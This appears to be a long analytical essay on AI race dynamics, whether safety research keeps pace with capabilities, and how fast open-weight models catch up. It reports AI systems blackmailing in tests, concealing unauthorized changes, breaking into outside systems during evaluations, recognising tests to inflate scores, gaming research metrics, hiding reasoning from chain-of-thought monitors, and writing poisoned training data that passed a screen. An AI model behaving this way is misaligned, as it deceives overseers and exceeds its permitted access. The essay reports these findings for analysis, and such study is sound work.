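The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, whereas real companies watch one another and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

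If the danger is high enough, the firms can hold back without a government requiring it, and racing is not an equilibrium. A firm that starts racing gains only a temporary lead, because its rival races to catch up, and both face the added danger in the meantime. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At low levels of danger, the firms race.

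Even a small ongoing risk of disaster leads to one if the race lasts long enough, because competing firms keep moving further ahead of safety research and the risk never falls. The firms accept this because they value distant profits less than near-term ones.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide what its internal models can do until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking away becomes more attractive. Armstrong and his co-authors found the opposite. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are more realistic for companies that compete over years and respond to each other's releases, which is a good argument for making firms disclose their internal capabilities.

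### When better safety knowledge leads to more risk

Safety research can also change how much risk developers choose to take. People who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, an effect economists call risk compensation. It usually cancels part of the safety benefit. Robert Trager and his co-authors have studied whether competition between AI developers could cancel the entire benefit of safety research. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive tool, which it explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

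Suppose two developers can each release either a careful version of an AI system, with a 5% chance of disaster, or a fast version, with a 45% chance. If both choose the same version, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast version beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each developer wants to win without a disaster. If both are careful, each has a 47.5% chance of doing so. Switching to the fast version would lower a developer's chance to 44% (80% × 55%), so neither switches.

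Then researchers find a way to halve the risk of both versions, to 2.5% and 22.5%. If its rival stays careful, a developer has a 48.75% chance of winning safely by staying careful too, but 80% × 77.5%, or 62%, by switching to the riskier version. Both developers switch, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 22.5%. Each now wins safely only 38.75% of the time, so both are worse off than before the discovery. The risk would fall back below 5% only after three more discoveries of the same size.

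The result depends on how careful the developers were at the start. If the fast version had originally carried a 40% risk, both developers would already have been using it, and the same discovery would have cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 20%. Modeling Cooperation makes the same point about companies at the "performance boundary", where further gains in performance cost too much to be worthwhile. These companies can't trade extra safety for extra performance, so safety research always reduces risk. It may not reduce risk when companies are already fairly careful and still have room to speed up.

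In Trager's model, a discovery raises total risk only if it helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice and treats lost benefits as the more realistic worry.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In this model, better safety more easily leads to an outright increase in risk. This can happen while the technology is still quite dangerous, but past a certain point better safety always lowers the risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they are already willing to deploy dangerous versions. The state most tempted to cut corners is a hostile one that is slightly behind, since a state far behind gives up.

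This is a reason to expect less from safety research when nothing limits what developers do with the results, but not a reason to stop it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, although it never removes the possibility of a race.

### Whether AI is a race at all

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, argued in Time in 2023 that AI differs from a classic arms race because the winner may be the AI itself rather than the country that gets ahead. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting, thinking "I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

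Grace's argument largely amounts to a claim that what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity is low, meaning that each team thinks a rival's success would be nearly as good as its own. If that is true, and a disaster would kill everyone, no one should race. In the paper's two-team example, both teams choose complete safety when enmity is 0.5. But Grace also notes that while most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care much more. The people who decide how fast to build AI may therefore have higher enmity than the public, who share the risk. This supports Grace's case for talks, commitments that others can check, and regulation, but gives little hope that companies will slow down by themselves.

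In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the United States is not in a race with China. They point out that there is no finish line, because neither country will stop developing AI when the other reaches some milestone. A lead also shrinks as competitors learn from the leader. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

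If they are right, the prize is smaller than developers think, and in Gan's model labs move more slowly when competition is weaker. Their argument is weakest where it answers the idea that AI could improve itself and lock in a lead. They reply that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity will be the bottleneck. But diminishing returns can still be large for a year or two, which may be long enough to matter.

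Even an accurate view of the race may not be enough to stop it. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race causes one, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat. They quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Similarly, Stafford and his co-authors recall that some designers of the atomic bomb worried until the first test that it might ignite the atmosphere, but went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb. According to the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg, the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

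### What developers have done under pressure

Competition can also reward safety. Arbel and Tokson note that users care about a system's reliability as well as its intelligence. A developer whose AI lies to customers will probably lose them.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view. In late September 2026 the company scrapped the model, which it had planned to release in October, because it fell short in tests of safety and alignment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model did not always tell users honestly what it had done, pushed ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff in which a model that stays strictly within its instructions can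 become lazy. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, a group of customers it competes for with Anthropic.

So a leading developer can abandon a model during intense competition, which the simplest models of an AI race would not predict. But paying customers notice dishonesty and overstepping, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for abandoning its model. Customers have no influence over models they never use, and many of the publicly known incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release.

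A danger to outsiders is a better test of a developer's restraint, and OpenAI faced one in August with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI strengthened its protections and released Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after the first report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown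 flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Developers usually add safeguards and then release the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and how Google DeepMind took extra precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after a warning about chemical and biological risk. Filters on what a model will answer slow a developer down only a little, and the race models predict that developers will protect their speed.

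Promises to stop put a company at a much greater disadvantage, and four leading developers had weakened or dropped theirs by June 2026. This is to be expected if a promise binds one company and slows its rivals only a little. But a company might also drop a pledge because it has changed its mind about the danger or can't tell whether it has reached the point at which it promised to stop. Weaker pledges also don't always lead to less cautious conduct. OpenAI paused work and scrapped a model within four months of that count, and in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model.

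Outsiders also see a biased sample, because a scrapped release makes news while a company that quietly lowers its standards and releases on time may never be noticed.

The timing also limits what we can learn from GPT-6.1 Astra. In the same month, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slower pace, so OpenAI had less reason than usual to fear that its main rival would pull ahead. OpenAI also lost little time, since its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026). We can't infer what OpenAI would do if caution meant a year's delay.

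## Whether safety research keeps pace with AI capabilities

When OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for a few weeks, the delay helped because the company had protections to add. A longer delay would help only if researchers could use the time to make models safer, or at least to learn how dangerous they are. How much caution helps therefore depends on how quickly safety research produces working methods and whether more powerful models make those methods obsolete first.

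### People, papers and money

Safety research is a small part of AI work by every available count. In the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese went through a list of organizations and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He arrived at about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other nontechnical work, fewer in total than OpenAI alone employed. His method misses most academics, as well as engineers who make AI systems safer under another job title.

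Paper counts give a similar impression. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to sort papers by topic and found that about 2% of AI research concerned safety. Its data ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Paper counts also poorly reflect work inside companies, which publish selectively and often in blog posts.

Spending on AI safety is hard to compare with spending on AI capabilities. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion for 2024, but there is no matching figure for safety because most of the spending happens inside companies that don't report it separately. Outsiders also can't easily check whether companies keep their promises on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded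 the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its promised share.

All three counts also leave out AI labor. Ten people directing a thousand AI agents may get more done than two hundred people without them, so the ratio of safety researchers to other researchers is a poor measure of their relative progress, and results are a better one.

### Scores on alignment tests

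Petri, an automated testing tool, provides one widely cited measure of alignment. An AI "auditor" holds long conversations with the model under test in realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior. A second AI model scores the conversations. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed such auditors because "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on."

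*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that the scores improved substantially over 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as the models became more capable. xAI was the exception. Rinehart thinks competition helped, because companies that want to release new models quickly need good tools for aligning them.

Newer figures are consistent with this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed recent scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and the Chinese technology site IT之家 lists them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Lower scores mean less misbehavior. The score fell as the underlying model got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

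### Safetywashing

A better score on a safety test can have causes other than safety research. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by collecting the results of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated one general capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that best accounts for the differences between models. This combination explained about three-quarters of the variation.

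Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks and compared these rankings with the ranking by general capability. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A company that simply trained a more capable model would therefore see its TruthfulQA score rise and could present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

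By contrast, scores on some tests of social bias were only weakly related to capability. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, because they knew more. If a problem shrinks as models improve, ordinary AI development will deal with much of it, so safety researchers can do more good on the problems that stay the same or get worse.

Kaplan's figures raise the same question, since the four Claude models rank in the same order by size as by alignment score. With only four models, this would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is weak evidence. But if the relationship is real, part of the improvement may come from capability rather than alignment work. The xAI result counts against capability explaining all of it, because xAI was also building very capable models in 2025 and didn't get the same improvement.

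### Models that recognize tests

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This could improve scores without improving conduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations that tempt it, but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, testers measure a rate of 2%, although the rate in real use is still 10%. Kaplan gave the same warning about the Claude scores.

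The best-known alignment test shows why progress in safety is hard to measure. In a 2025 study, researchers gave models access to a fictional company's emails, and in one version Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic changed its training, and several later models never attempted blackmail in the test, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that the models' prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results.

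New scenarios still produced bad behavior in 2026. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed them in 11 of those runs. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce failures, so these rates don't describe everyday use. But they show that removing one kind of misbehavior from a familiar test reveals little about how a model will act in an unfamiliar one.

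### The 2026 testing incidents

Some of the year's most serious failures happened while companies were testing their models. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

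Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In each, a model's instructions described a security exercise in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, they noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as severe.

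A leading safety-minded developer took about seven months to notice that its model had broken into someone else's system, and it noticed partly because it was preparing for an outside review. Once someone decided to look, though, AI made it practical to search 9.2 million transcripts for misconduct, more than any team of people could have read.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic regularly publishes its own assessments of the risks its models pose. The 186-page August 2026 edition raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit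 the damage if it had.

METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

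The review was relatively light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than their agreement, because if a model is safe only because it can't do much harm, each gain in capability weakens the case for its safety, and only better alignment or safeguards can make up for that.

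METR reached a similar conclusion about AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests were by then too easy to show how much further the models had advanced.

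### Seeing how models reason

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network's internal activity means, is one way around unreliable tests. A complete account of that activity would let researchers check a model's aims directly, instead of relying on how it behaves when it may know it is being watched.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave up a complete account of a model's mechanisms as its main goal. In an update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that this had proven difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

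Developers currently rely heavily on a simpler method. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and another model can check it for signs of trouble. This works less well as models improve. Kaplan acknowledged that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contained when told to. Kaplan still expects monitoring to catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, if developers also strengthen the monitoring models.

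OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is less hopeful about existing methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he predicts that the main forms of alignment auditing will degrade further and wants developers to commit to staying below a certain capability limit until they have, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Interpretability could be that successor, but its most useful tools are still too unreliable to replace it.

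### How fast capabilities are improving

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress inside a leading company comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

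The estimate is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One person's faster work also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

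Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the decision by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on the judgment of METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

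OpenAI released more data on a narrower measure. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of around 37%. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of around 47%.

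Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A developer starting from 0.76 would need about two years and nine months to three years and eight months to reach that range at the old rate, and five or six months at the new rate.

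This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on an index that combines many capability tests (149 against 137). Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable.

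Part of the recent drop may also be a one-time gain. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with automation playing a smaller part. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the rate should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

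### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project moved its predictions much earlier because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and say that companies are not on track to align such systems.

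Much of this rests on one estimate, Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's assessment as implying that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had instead overestimated progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group deserves credit for publishing its errors, but because it has erred in both directions, its predictions of particular years don't deserve much confidence.

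There is also a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Both companies may have got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later. In that case, AI assistance explains much less of the change than METR believes, and progress will continue at its current speed.

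Skeptics also doubt that benchmarks reflect ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than benchmark trends predict. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Even the lower estimates leave a sizable chance that the 18-month horizon Anthropic's interpretability team chose is too long, so these disagreements matter less for safety planning than they might seem to.

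### Which safety work AI can do

AI that does research can speed up both safety work and capability work. Which it speeds up more depends on how much of each consists of tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI agent can try thousands of ideas, but this helps only if there is a reliable way to identify the good ones.

Capability research often has a clear measure of success. METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where ideas are judged by training time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. With budgets of up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and older models made no real progress. Newer models have since come out, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,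 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes research-related abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

Some alignment problems have a similarly clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work.

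The team found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the agents' best method on a full-scale Claude model. Some agents had tried to raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the setup. AI can also automate research into making models worse. In October, other Anthropic researchers had Claude write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. Both tasks suit AI because a program can score every attempt.

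Many important safety questions have no such score. No quick test can show whether a well-behaved model would stay well behaved if it had more power, or whether a 186-page safety argument has missed something. People can judge such work only slowly, and a misaligned AI researcher might produce flawed safety research that looks convincing.

Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If a fraction *p* of the work is checkable, the whole takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/10 of its former time. If 80% of capability research is checkable, it runs about 3.6 times as fast. If only half of safety research is, it runs about 1.8 times as fast, so it speeds up but still falls behind. The percentages are invented, but the gap appears whenever safety work is less checkable. Pachocki similarly predicts that AI will help alignment significantly, but probably not fast enough to allow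 the full possible acceleration in pretraining.

Companies could offset this by giving safety teams more computing power and AI agents, since the calculation assumes that each side keeps its existing share. Researchers can also make more safety questions checkable, for example by deliberately training a model to be misaligned and testing whether human or AI auditors can detect it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can score the auditors and improve them. Anthropic's August risk report draws on such tests but rates them as weaker evidence than Anthropic's experience with earlier models. A flaw that researchers planted may also be easier to find than one that training produced by accident.

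## How soon less careful developers catch up

Better alignment at Anthropic or OpenAI does not make another company's models safer. Once one developer has shown that AI can do something, others usually manage it too, and some of them take fewer precautions. Estimates of the delay range from about two to ten months, depending on the models and abilities compared.

### How a capability spreads

A developer can catch up partly by waiting. Chips become cheaper and researchers get more out of each calculation, so the cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains that more developers can then afford each capability, but the richest companies can use the same savings to train better models. Those companies therefore tend to reach new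 capabilities first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread. This gives everyone else some warning of a dangerous ability, though not much. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of the most advanced models within a year.

Followers also need to do less research, because a company that knows an approach works can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it. Competitors gained that knowledge from OpenAI's o1. Sometimes a developer can also make a lot of progress without training a new model from scratch. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict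 text.

In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheap because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the trial and error that led to good answers. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result.

People disagree about how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many observers think it explains most of Chinese companies' recent gains, and several of those companies deny it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, concludes that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude models to build Kimi K3, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story." Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion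 parameters, and its size accounts for many of its gains. By a preliminary estimate, it was also no better than the existing trend for Chinese models predicted. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains Z.ai's progress more simply, saying the company is very good at its work and has been building this line of models for longer than almost anyone.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else gets the capability at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), describes the risk of misuse as irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies.

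A careful company can slow some of this. It can't stop chips from getting cheaper, and keeping its methods secret works only until a product shows that they exist. It can do more about distillation, by closing suspicious accounts and hiding its models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defenses in October and that hidden reasoning has become an obstacle for DeepSeek. A company can also prevent rivals from distilling a model by denying them access to it, but restricting access reduces sales. It can keep its own weights private but can't stop others from publishing theirs.

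### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag with an index that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each open-weight model, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 first scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

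The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so any measurement of it depends partly on the date. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on October 16, it reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

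The two estimates differ partly because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro when Epoch AI made its comparison. The model scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to Moonshot's own results, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, and three leading closed models scored between 83 and 100. The cybersecurity lag has therefore probably shrunk since October.

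They also measure different abilities, and hacking isn't always where open-weight models are furthest behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, and rated it level with a closed model from December 2025 overall but with one from February 2026 at hacking. The later reversal likely happened because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, both in April. AISI estimated that the open-weight models of spring and early summer were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, but warned that this estimate didn't show how fast anyone would match the April jumps.

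The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can practice on public questions, so private tests probably better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

On easier hacking tasks there may be almost no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that an Israeli security firm had planted in web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm didn't test any of Anthropic's models. The lag is clearer on harder tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test in which Kimi K3 scored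 32% on ExploitBench but failed on all 41 tasks to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. The best closed models, with their safeguards turned off, achieved that result on an average of 20 of the 41. The lag on the hardest tasks matters most for catastrophic attacks, and a general index may not show it.

All of these methods measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available, but its developer may have had it for weeks or months by then. The true lead over open-weight models is therefore longer than the measured one. Developers of open-weight models also hold some models back, which narrows the technical lead. But an attacker without access to any developer's private models has to wait until someone publishes the weights.

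### Whether the lag will last

The evidence on the trend is mixed. Epoch AI estimated that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. Interconnects describes a steady gap of about six months, which is surprising given how much more money and computing power the leading American companies have.

The nonprofit Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they lag closed models by 4.4 months, using METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They probably won't, because distillation and borrowed methods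 help only a developer that is behind. The more recent Tom's Hardware article suggests that the Chinese lag could widen to as much as nine months, as American companies resist distillation and the US government restricts rentals of advanced chips.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz said in July that the gap is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." If frontier models are improving twice as fast as they were, a three-month lag today leaves followers as far behind in ability as a six-month lag used to.

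### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner would rather accept that a capability will spread and use this buffer to prepare. As training gets cheaper, stopping the spread would take increasingly intrusive control over who may use computers and for what.

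The exposure window is the time a defense needs minus the buffer. Suppose a company's new model can find and exploit a kind of software flaw that earlier models missed. Defenders need eight months, three to find and repair the flaws with the new model's help and five to get the repairs onto most people's computers. If an open-weight model can do the same after six and a half months, the window is a month and a half. If it takes only three months, the window is five months. At an average of two serious attacks a month, the shorter window would allow three attacks and the longer one ten.

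If the lag is six and a half months but the company keeps the model secret for the first two, defenders start two months late, and the window grows from one and a half months to three and a half. A private lead protects the public only if the company shares what it knows with defenders.

Anthropic tried to do this with Mythos Preview in April by giving the model to selected organizations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts the time between Anthropic's announcement and the arrival of a comparably dangerous open-weight model at about five months. That may be long enough to repair important software, but it is much too short for defenses that involve factories and clinics, such as vaccines.

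Some people will have to wait longer than others, because the best open-weight models are too large for most computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. But their size won't stop a government or a well-funded gang, and large models can be cheap to use through a hosting company. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested.

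### Are the followers careless?

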